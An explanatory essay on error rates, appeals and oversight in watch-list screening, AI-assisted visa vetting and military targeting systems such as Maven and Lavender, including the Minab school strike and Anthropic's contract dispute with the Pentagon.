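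In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed and detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because she was on the No Fly List. An FBI agent had put her there by accident. The nomination form told him to tick the lists she should *not* be on, and he ticked the ones he wanted her on. He discovered the mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. A federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in her favour the next year.

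The agencies that used Ibrahim's record had no reason to doubt it, because it looked like any other. Reviewers can catch this kind of error only by going back to the agent or the original evidence. The same would be true if a language model invented a meeting in an otherwise convincing nomination.

Even a correct list can harm a traveller whose name resembles one on it. The Oversight Board found that 40% of people initially flagged as possible matches did not match. According to CBS News, the official in charge of airline complaints said in late 2006 that about 30,000 passengers had been mistakenly matched over the previous year. Fingerprints and photographs reduce such mix-ups, but they can't show whether a correctly matched person deserves to be listed.

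### Appealing against a secret

Travellers who think the list has caused them trouble can complain to the Department of Homeland Security. GAO examined about 20,000 complaints that Americans made between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 of them concerned the watch list. Of these, 171 led to no change, 88 to the person's removal and 9 to a move to a less restrictive part of the list. The other 21 came from people whom officials had mistaken for someone on the list.

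Leaving out those 21 gives 268 complainants who were on the list, and 88 of them, about a third, came off it. The Oversight Board gives the same total and roughly the same share. This share isn't the list's error rate, because some of the 88 may have belonged there until an investigation closed, and people with good grounds may be more likely to complain. But it is high for a system in which Americans' records are supposedly reviewed every year.

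Homeland Security has described 98% of complainants as "false positives" whose names resembled others in the database, according to CBS News. In GAO's figures for the later period, however, mistaken identity accounted for only about one in 1,000 complaints, and most had other causes, such as random selection for a search.

The government's general policy is neither to confirm nor deny that a person is listed. It argues that disclosure could reveal informants and methods, and that a real suspect who learned of an investigation could destroy evidence or change behaviour. These are serious reasons, but the policy removes the best check on a false statement. Rosa, the refused loan applicant, could compare the lender's letter with her payslip. A man listed because of a meeting he never attended may be the only person who can prove he was elsewhere, but the government will not tell him the date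 of the meeting.

Americans on the No Fly List have somewhat stronger rights. After complaining about being refused boarding, they can ask the government to confirm their status and, where possible, give the reasons. In the period GAO studied, nine people asked for more information. Officials moved one to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. One person went on to a formal appeal, which ended without removal from the list.

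Lawsuits are slow, and the government usually withholds the evidence in court as well. It can also remove someone from the list during a case and then argue that nothing is left to decide, as it did with Yonas Fikre, an American citizen. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2024 because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for the same conduct.

The Oversight Board suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearance see the classified evidence. This would help more than another internal review, since the lawyer would have a reason to look for mistakes. The remedy would still be incomplete if the lawyer couldn't ask the client about the evidence. The Board also recommended telling Americans that they are on the Selectee List if officers have repeatedly pulled them aside and they have complained. Neither proposal would help most listed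 people, who are foreigners.

GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, including time limits for handling complaints. By August 2025 the agencies had fully carried out one of them. President Trump had by then dismissed most of the Oversight Board's members. The board still had only one member in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

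### Why an accurate tool raises mostly false alarms

Errors and weak redress matter more when a government screens whole populations, because real threats are rare. Suppose it screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are threats, with a tool that catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

true flags = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false flags = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

If one person in 100,000 is a terrorist and a tool classifies 99.9% of people correctly, fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags will be terrorists. A tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of people but would find no terrorists.

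If b is the base rate, s the share of threats caught and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Half the flags are right when there are as many false flags as true ones. With these numbers, that requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 (99 false flags among 9,999,900 people), roughly as low as the base rate. For nine flags in ten to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 900,000. Catching more threats hardly helps, since even a perfect catch rate adds only one true flag.

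Such performance would be hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, showing a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 requires testing the tool on about 300,000 harmless people with no false flags. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of threats requires testing it on about 300 known threats and catching them all, but the population in the example contains only 100.

A much larger share of the tool's flags would be correct if it examined only people about whom an agency already has specific intelligence. Among 10,000 such people, 50 might be real threats. The same tool would produce about 50 true flags and 10 false ones, so more than 80% of its flags would be correct. This is a reason to use a model to sort existing leads and to be wary of using it to search everyone's messages for new ones.

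### The case for screening

Officials don't treat every flag as proof. Russ Travers, who helped create the list, told CBS News that a listing means "This person needs a closer look." Monte Hawkins, who helped oversee watch-list policy for President Biden, said that people are on the list for a reason and that the vast majority are not American citizens or permanent residents.

The arithmetic can support this view. If a false flag leads only to an extra search that costs the traveller and the state a combined $200, 10,000 of them cost $2 million, far less than the loss of one aircraft. A second review can also raise the share of flags that are correct. If reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless people and kept 95% of the real threats, about 100 false flags and 94 true ones would remain. At two hours a case, the review would take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 11 people.

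In November 2009 the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab told American embassy staff in Nigeria that he was worried about his son's extremism. Officials entered the son in the TIDE database but did not put him on the screening list. On Christmas Day Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, which failed to explode properly. A stricter standard of evidence would have made officials more likely to leave such people off the list.

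It is harder to establish how far the list prevents attacks. *Mullin touts 1,900 'terrorists' nabbed in US under Trump* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports Markwayne Mullin's claim that the Trump administration had arrested 1,900 "known terrorists" who entered the country under Biden. A count of arrests doesn't show how many of those people planned violence, or how many others the same screening flagged wrongly. Just Security objects that the government has never publicly demonstrated that the list contributes meaningfully to security. Secrecy may explain the lack of public evidence, but it also prevents outsiders from testing whether the list improves security.

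Screening becomes harder to justify as the penalty for being flagged grows. An extra search lasts minutes, while a flight ban can separate someone from their family for years. A government that accepts many false alarms when it selects people for extra searches therefore needs much better evidence before it bans someone from flying.

### Catch and Revoke

People flagged under the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme can face a severe penalty. Axios reported in March 2025 that the department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Axios did not identify the software as a language model, and the department hasn't published its error rate.

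If the tool were a language model, it could hallucinate a post that the student never wrote, which an official could catch by opening the account. Misreading a real post is harder to catch, because a student who quotes a slogan to criticise it has still posted it. Whether a post "supports" a group is also partly a matter of opinion, so even careful officials could disagree. American law mostly bars courts from reviewing a visa revocation, so the student has few ways to correct a mistake.

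Three unions, including the United Auto Workers, sued the State Department and Homeland Security in October 2025. They argue that the government violates the First Amendment by using AI and other automated tools to search visa holders' posts for views it dislikes, and that their members have censored themselves as a result. By this argument, the programme would do harm even if the software classified every post correctly.

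Evidence from a separate lawsuit by university teachers suggests that AI was not the only source of names. Peter Hatch, a homeland security intelligence official, testified in July 2025 that his analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators profile people they consider hostile to Israel. A biased list would produce biased results whether people or software reviewed it.

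### What is known about language models in vetting

Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of its AI uses lists a service that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to sort tips from the public. At least one large language model in the service writes a short summary of each tip. If a summary adds a weapon that the caller never mentioned, an agent may arrive expecting violence. The agent can prevent this by reading the original tip, which is usually short.

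The inventory can't show whether language models draft watch-list nominations, which are different from tips, because the federal rules for these inventories exempt intelligence agencies and national security systems. Most nomination work happens there.

Other reports leave the technology unclear or describe human work. Burt (2026), in *Interpol builds huge database and IDs 126 terrorist suspects from face biometrics*, describes officers using "AI agents" to collect data, remove duplicate faces and check image quality. Burt doesn't call them language models, and a false face match would not be a hallucination. Klippenstein (2026), in *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort*, found a contractor's job advertisement for an analyst who would join a "watchlisting team" that supports ICE and nominate people for a watch list. Homeland Security had denied running a database of domestic terrorists.

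In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Faiza Patel (2026) of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, warned that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. The government and its suppliers had already disagreed about this. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New York Times report that the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. OpenAI left the National Security Agency out of its own Pentagon contract, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense*.

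Patel's second article, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* in Just Security, is about intercepted messages. Under Section 702, a surveillance law, the NSA collects the communications of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans, without individual warrants. The programme had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. The law lapsed in June 2026, but the programme continues under earlier court approvals. A separate presidential order allows the NSA to collect messages overseas in bulk without court supervision.

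A language model could read thousands of these messages together and interpret slang or hints that a keyword search would miss, which could help find a real plot. It could also weaken the rules that protect Americans. Those rules apply when an analyst types in an American's name or email address, and they leave a record of the search. But an analyst could ask a model who is organising a protest and get a name without typing one.

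Patel also explains why agencies would struggle to measure the model's errors. If the model flags a man who never attacks anyone, the flag may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him. If it doesn't flag a man who later attacks, it may have missed the signs, or there may have been none to find. Hospitals, by contrast, can confirm many diagnoses later. Hallucinations are easier to check, because an agency can compare the model's report with the original message, even if nobody can say what the message's author would have done.

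American intelligence standards require analysts to identify the source of each claim, describe its credibility and separate facts from inferences. Patel doubts that a language model can meet these standards, because it draws on patterns in its training text and may answer the same question differently each time. Patel is too pessimistic about systems that retrieve specific reports and link to them, since a reader can open each link. But the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested worked this way and still misdescribed their sources, and a reader can't tell from a link whether an informant was lying.

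The government has not disclosed whether it uses such retrieval systems on intercepted messages, whether any language model drafts or reviews watch-list nominations, or how often such a model invents or omits evidence. Patel wants Congress to make agencies disclose how their models perform and how they affect Americans. An agency could publish error rates from a test on old, closed cases without naming a suspect or a source.

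If agencies use a model to draft nominations, the most important safeguard is having someone read the original evidence. Suppose the model summarises 40 intercepted messages and adds a meeting that none of them mentions. An official approves the summary, and two more offices review it. If all three read only the summary, nobody has checked the meeting against the messages. A link from each claim to the exact message would let the first reviewer find the error in a minute, and showing exculpatory messages beside the incriminating ones would help reviewers notice omissions.

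Removing stale entries would be a safer first use for a language model. Officials told CBS News that some people should probably come off the list but the agencies lack the staff to audit every file regularly. At ten minutes a file, checking a million files would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 people working for a year. A model could pick out files whose investigation had closed or whose subject had died, and an official could check each one against the original record. A mistaken suggestion would waste ten minutes of the official's time, and any stale entry the model missed would stay on the list, as it does now.

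## Military targeting: the Maven system and the strike on the school in Minab

An out-of-date entry in a military target database can do more harm than one on a watch list, because it can get people killed rather than kept off a flight, and no appeal can correct that. American forces reportedly relied on such an entry on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The military was using Maven, a targeting system that by then included Anthropic's language model Claude, and members of Congress soon asked whether AI had picked the school.

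### How Maven proposes targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with image-recognition software. The company Palantir has since turned it into the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the system combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should attack a target, by what route and with which weapon. Officers who used to consult eight or nine systems can now do all of this on one screen.

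In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, Ben Van Roo divides the work into six steps. He worked on Maven-related projects from 2018 to 2020 and now runs a company that sells AI to the American military, so he has inside knowledge and a commercial interest.

1. Identify objects or people of interest.
2. Locate them.
3. Filter out everything that isn't a lawful target.
4. Rank the remaining targets by priority.
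5. Assign each one to a unit.
6. Fire.

By 2024 Maven could perform four of the six. It does so with several kinds of software, which fail in different ways:

- Image-recognition models scan satellite and drone pictures for military equipment. They learned from at least four million labelled objects. A typical error would be to mistake a lorry for a missile launcher.
- Databases hold what intelligence agencies have recorded about each site, such as its location and use, and link it to new reports. A typical error is an entry that was once correct and has gone out of date.
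- The language model reads reports and answers questions in ordinary English. It could hallucinate, for example by adding a military use that no report mentions.

Palantir added Claude in late 2024. According to Van Roo, officers can question the database through Claude in a chat window, and Palantir's software can also run Claude automatically to read entries and write new ones. Claude doesn't run the image recognition or match weapons to targets. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list all the radar stations or missile batteries in an area, rank them by importance and get a new list within minutes of an attack.

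Published accounts disagree about how close Claude comes to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps find points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it. Claude may not have been the only language model in use. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reports that the government acknowledged using Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran.

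### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to Air Force Times. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports two missiles, while Just Security describes three strikes.

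A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, notes that the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. The mission did not conclude that anyone knew the building was a school. If the mission is right, the missiles hit their intended target, but the planners were wrong about what was there.

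Reported death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. Iranian officials count at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, attributes the figure of 156 to Minab's prosecutor and also cites independent investigators, who counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other reports give higher totals: more than 170 in Klare's article, at least 175 in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, and nearly 200 from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). The exact number is hard to settle because Iran did not give the UN investigators the free access they had asked for. In all the accounts, most of the dead were children.

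### An entry years out of date

The school had once been part of the naval base. Xinhua, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), all drawing on American press investigations, describe how the site changed:

- In 2013, satellite images showed the school and the base on the same site.
- By 2016, a wall separated the two and the school had its own entrances.
- In 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.
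- In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database.
- In December 2025, images showed people apparently playing in the school yard.

The school also had a website and was active on social media, but the target database still classed the building as military when the war began.

Three people told CNN that the military's two target databases, MIDB and MARS, carried warnings that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. According to Xinhua's summary of their account, senior commanders ignored the warnings while the Pentagon's leaders were pressing for targets quickly. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

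Analysts who were short of time updated the most threatening targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. This order was sensible because a launcher can move within an hour. But many lower-priority targets stayed on the list with information up to ten years old. Buildings don't move, so the military could have waited to strike unchecked ones until someone had looked at a recent photograph. Waiting might have reduced the first day's surprise, but that would have mattered much less for a building on the edge of a base than for a launcher ready to fire.

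Other checks were missing. Erfan, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, writes that the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten such staff to one, and nobody with that job reviewed the Minab site. Specialists can compare satellite images over time to spot changes, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked them to. A reviewer with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it.

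### What officials have confirmed

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the school strike. By March, a preliminary inquiry had found that the United States was probably responsible. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, as Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*.

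CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that the inquiry had sat with a military command for months, and that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) wrote *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

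The fullest official document is therefore the UN mission's September report. The mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the mission found no sign of military use of the school. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible.

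Most of the detail about databases and warnings comes from unnamed officials, so the published findings could change it. Reuters writes that, according to the UN report, American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits poorly with the account of an old database entry because it would be a separate error, although both could have contributed.

### No public evidence of a hallucination

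No public evidence shows that a language model hallucinated in the Minab case, or even that Claude processed the school's entry. Outdated data would be enough to explain the reported mistake, because the building had been part of a military site and the database did not reflect the change. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology.

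Later reports described a larger role for AI. In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. The last of these concerns Maven as a whole. According to CCTV, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. This would be automation bias even if no language model was involved, because people trusted software to make a check it did not make.

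Before the strike, some staff thought Maven was looking for old data, but Palantir considered this the military's job. According to Erfan, the company told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. This suggests that the check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide these functions earlier.

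### How a summary can hide the age of a record

A language model can make old data more dangerous without inventing anything. Suppose a database holds this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Building | 14 |
| Use | Naval barracks |
| Last verified | 2013 |

An officer asks what is known about Building 14, and the model's answer is that it is a barracks on a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A reviewer who compares the answer with the entry will find that it gives the same use for the building. The answer omits only the entry's date, which was the one sign that the entry might be wrong.

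Van Roo calls this problem "the fluency trap". On a screen of separate fields, a reader can easily see that a box is empty or that a date of 2013 is old. A confidently worded summary can hide both. He doesn't know whether this happened at Minab. The danger grows when other software uses the summary to rank targets or draft a strike plan, because the people who read those documents may never see the original entry.

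In a medical summary, this would be called an omission, so a test that counted only hallucinations would miss it. Van Roo proposes giving a model files with known out-of-date entries and counting how often it flags them. He also wants tests of how often models miss protected sites, compared with people under the same time pressure. He writes that AI companies have published nothing on how their models perform in such work. His estimate that a language model improves the accuracy of targeting decisions by 5–8% at best is an illustration and isn't based on measurement.

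Ordinary software can detect an old entry without a language model, by comparing the date of the last check with today's date, and can hold back any target above a set age. But the databases reportedly did carry warnings, and commanders went ahead anyway. A hard limit like those Lonkar proposes for critical items would be stronger than a warning, because it would block the target until someone entered a new verification. Commanders would object that a rigid limit could delay an urgent strike. They could exempt mobile targets, where the latest sighting matters more than the age of the file, and still apply the limit to buildings.

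A language model might also have helped. The analyst's 2019 note was in one system and the target entry in another, and a model with access to both could have put them side by side. Van Roo thinks language models could improve accuracy most in filtering out unlawful targets, because this means comparing written rules, legal opinions and reports about civilians, but he adds that failure is also most lethal at this step. A military using a model this way should let it remove targets from the list or send them for review, but not certify them as safe to attack. A wrong suggestion would then mostly waste an analyst's time, as with stale watch-list entries.

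### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Nobody has published the share of these targets that were wrong. If it were 1%, then

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 wrong targets on the first day

and 130 over the 38 days. An error rate that would be excellent for sorting letters would therefore produce ten mistaken attacks in a day. Some might hit empty buildings and others a full school, so the average would say little about the harm.

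To have a 95% chance of attacking 1,000 targets without a single mistake, the military would need an error rate p that satisfies

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.95

which gives about 1 in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating such a rate would take about 60,000 correct targets in a row, more than four times the number struck in those 38 days. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Errors from old data tend to come in groups, because the analysts who skip one low-priority building usually skip others like it.

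Most of the speed came from parts of Maven that existed before Palantir added Claude. Van Roo cites 2024 figures in which a senior targeting officer could process 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. In 45 seconds, an officer can confirm that a file is complete but can't compare ten years of satellite images. Army planners have spoken of reaching 1,000 decisions an hour.

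Fast software can still leave time for careful checks. If comparing images took half an hour per building, checking 1,000 buildings would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. The military could have spent some of the time Maven saved on this work. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use such systems to generate as many potential targets as possible.

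The case for the software is that people also make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A system that combines all the intelligence might prevent some such errors. Cooper said in March that AI tools help commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing tasks. He thinks checking the results of each strike matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without those checks, the military can't know whether Maven makes fewer mistakes than the process it replaced.

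### What the 60% figure measures

Critics of Maven often say that it is about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figures come from *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Katrina Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article. They measure how often Maven's image-recognition software and soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks. In snow, the software's accuracy fell below 30%.

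The comparison supports having a person look at the picture, but it can't show that 40% of the targets in Iran were wrong. It dates from two years before the war, before Palantir added Claude. It covers only the recognition of objects, while a target also passes through databases, legal review and human approval. It is also irrelevant to the reported mistake at Minab, because even a program that recognised every tank would not have corrected an entry that described a school as a military building.

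### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system shows the risk of checking a system's output only very briefly when it has a known error rate. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used Lavender to find suspected militants in Gaza. It reportedly used surveillance data, such as membership of a messaging group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone, to give nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Lavender could wrongly mark someone as a militant, but it isn't a language model and couldn't hallucinate text as Claude can.

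According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that about 10% of them were not militants. It then approved the system for general use. At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. If the 10% held for all of them,

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people

would have been marked by mistake. The real number could be higher, because the result depends on whom the army counted as a militant. One source said that the data used to train Lavender had included civil defence workers.

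An officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. To catch those errors, the officer would have needed evidence that Lavender had not used.

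The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. Outsiders can't check either account because the scores, the sample and the records of individual strikes are secret.

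## Who may authorise a strike: the law of war, weapons policy and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Israeli military says its analysts examine each target independently, and the law of war requires anyone who plans an attack to make some check of this kind. The main written source of that duty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has never ratified it but accepts its basic rules on attacks as binding. Those rules concern how carefully people act, and neither they nor American weapons policy sets a maximum error rate for the software people rely on.

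### What the law requires before an attack

Three rules apply to every attack:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian buildings.
- Proportionality: they may not attack even a military objective if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precautions: planners must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

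If attackers are unsure whether a building such as a school has a military use, the treaty requires them to presume that it has none. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and a platoon under fire can check much less than a headquarters choosing targets a week ahead.

The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Suppose a commander studies last week's images and two independent reports before striking a barracks, but a family had moved in that morning. The attack may have been lawful even though it killed civilians. A commander who strikes a building on the strength of a ten-year-old entry, without opening the recent photographs on file, breaks the duty to verify the target even if the building turns out to be a barracks.

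A fixed error rate is the wrong standard for both checking targets and judging proportionality. Even if a targeting system is right 99% of the time, an officer still has to check the target at hand, because it may be a mistake that a glance at a photograph would reveal. Proportionality is even harder to reduce to a number, since it compares expected deaths with military advantage and the two have no common unit.

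Error rates still matter as evidence. A commander who knows a source is wrong about one person in ten, as Israeli officers reportedly knew of Lavender, has a reason to check its output more closely. Better software can also raise the standard expected of commanders. If a program can compare ten years of satellite images in seconds, that comparison becomes feasible, and a commander has less excuse for skipping it.

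The treaty places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A language model can't hold a legal duty, so the person who approves its recommendation remains responsible for verifying the target.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does.

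| Type of weapon | The operator's part | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or group of targets | No |
| Supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an attack | Yes, except for some defences against objects such as incoming missiles |
| Fully autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses against objects |

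The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive permits fully autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief. A commander can exercise "human judgment" by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon, without controlling it by hand. The American government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons. Allies use similar wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO one of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

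The testing rules require a weapon to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. If a weapon needs the extra review, three senior officials must approve it before development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A substantial change to the algorithms can require a fresh review, which would be a heavy burden if the weapon used a language model that its developer replaces every few months.

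The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work but gives no figure. It also requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the department accepts the use of numbers in testing even though the law of war doesn't provide them.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A law for the 2026 budget year requires that Congress be told of any waiver.

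These rules are changing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (The White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable systems that people can monitor and correct. The same month, a Senate committee voted for rules that stress human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set deadlines for the work, according to a 2 December report (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

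### Software that only recommends

The 2023 directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, or to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and mines. Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not usually treated as a weapon, so the directive's requirements for testing and senior review may not apply to it, even though it may influence far more strikes than a single drone.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that officials read the directive too narrowly. The definition of an autonomous weapon covers anything that can select and engage targets without further human action, so it could include software that commands a fleet of drones as well as an individual drone. CSIS wants the update to include this clarification. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions rather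 than a complete rewrite, because people already use the existing terms interchangeably.

Neither change would necessarily cover a system like Maven. If an officer approves each target, a person has at least formally selected it, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous under the definition, whether the officer spent 45 seconds or half an hour on the file. To close this gap, the Pentagon would have to test recommendation software for the errors it introduces, regardless of who gives the final approval.

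### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's model Claude was already in use across the Pentagon when the company and the department disagreed over contract terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

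Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, named two uses that the company would not allow, and gave a different kind of reason for each. ("Department of War" is the Defense Department's second name.)

The first was mass surveillance of Americans, which Amodei called incompatible with democratic values. The government can legally buy commercial data without a warrant. AI could combine that data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a more accurate model would make this objection stronger.

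The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Anthropic objected mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

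Neither limit ruled out Claude's reported use in Maven, because officers approved the targets. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported uses including intelligence analysis and operational planning, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. The dispute was therefore about a possible future use, and its outcome would not have changed how the military chose its targets in Iran.

The government replied that such decisions were not the company's to make. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A serious argument for this position is that voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and that an army can't plan around software whose maker might withdraw it during a war. NSPM-11 later ordered agencies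 to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on.

The law of war sets no error rate, so "any lawful use" can in principle include uses for which nobody knows whether the model is good enough. The law does forbid weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military target, and the directive requires lawyers to review each new weapon. A very unreliable model should fail that review, but a moderately unreliable one might pass, and the supplier may know more about its failures than the lawyers do.

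### The supply-chain label in court

On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that the government had never before publicly applied this label to an American firm. The military kept using Claude. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to supply it at nominal cost during the changeover so that troops would not lose it in the middle of major combat. The Department of War ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

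Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

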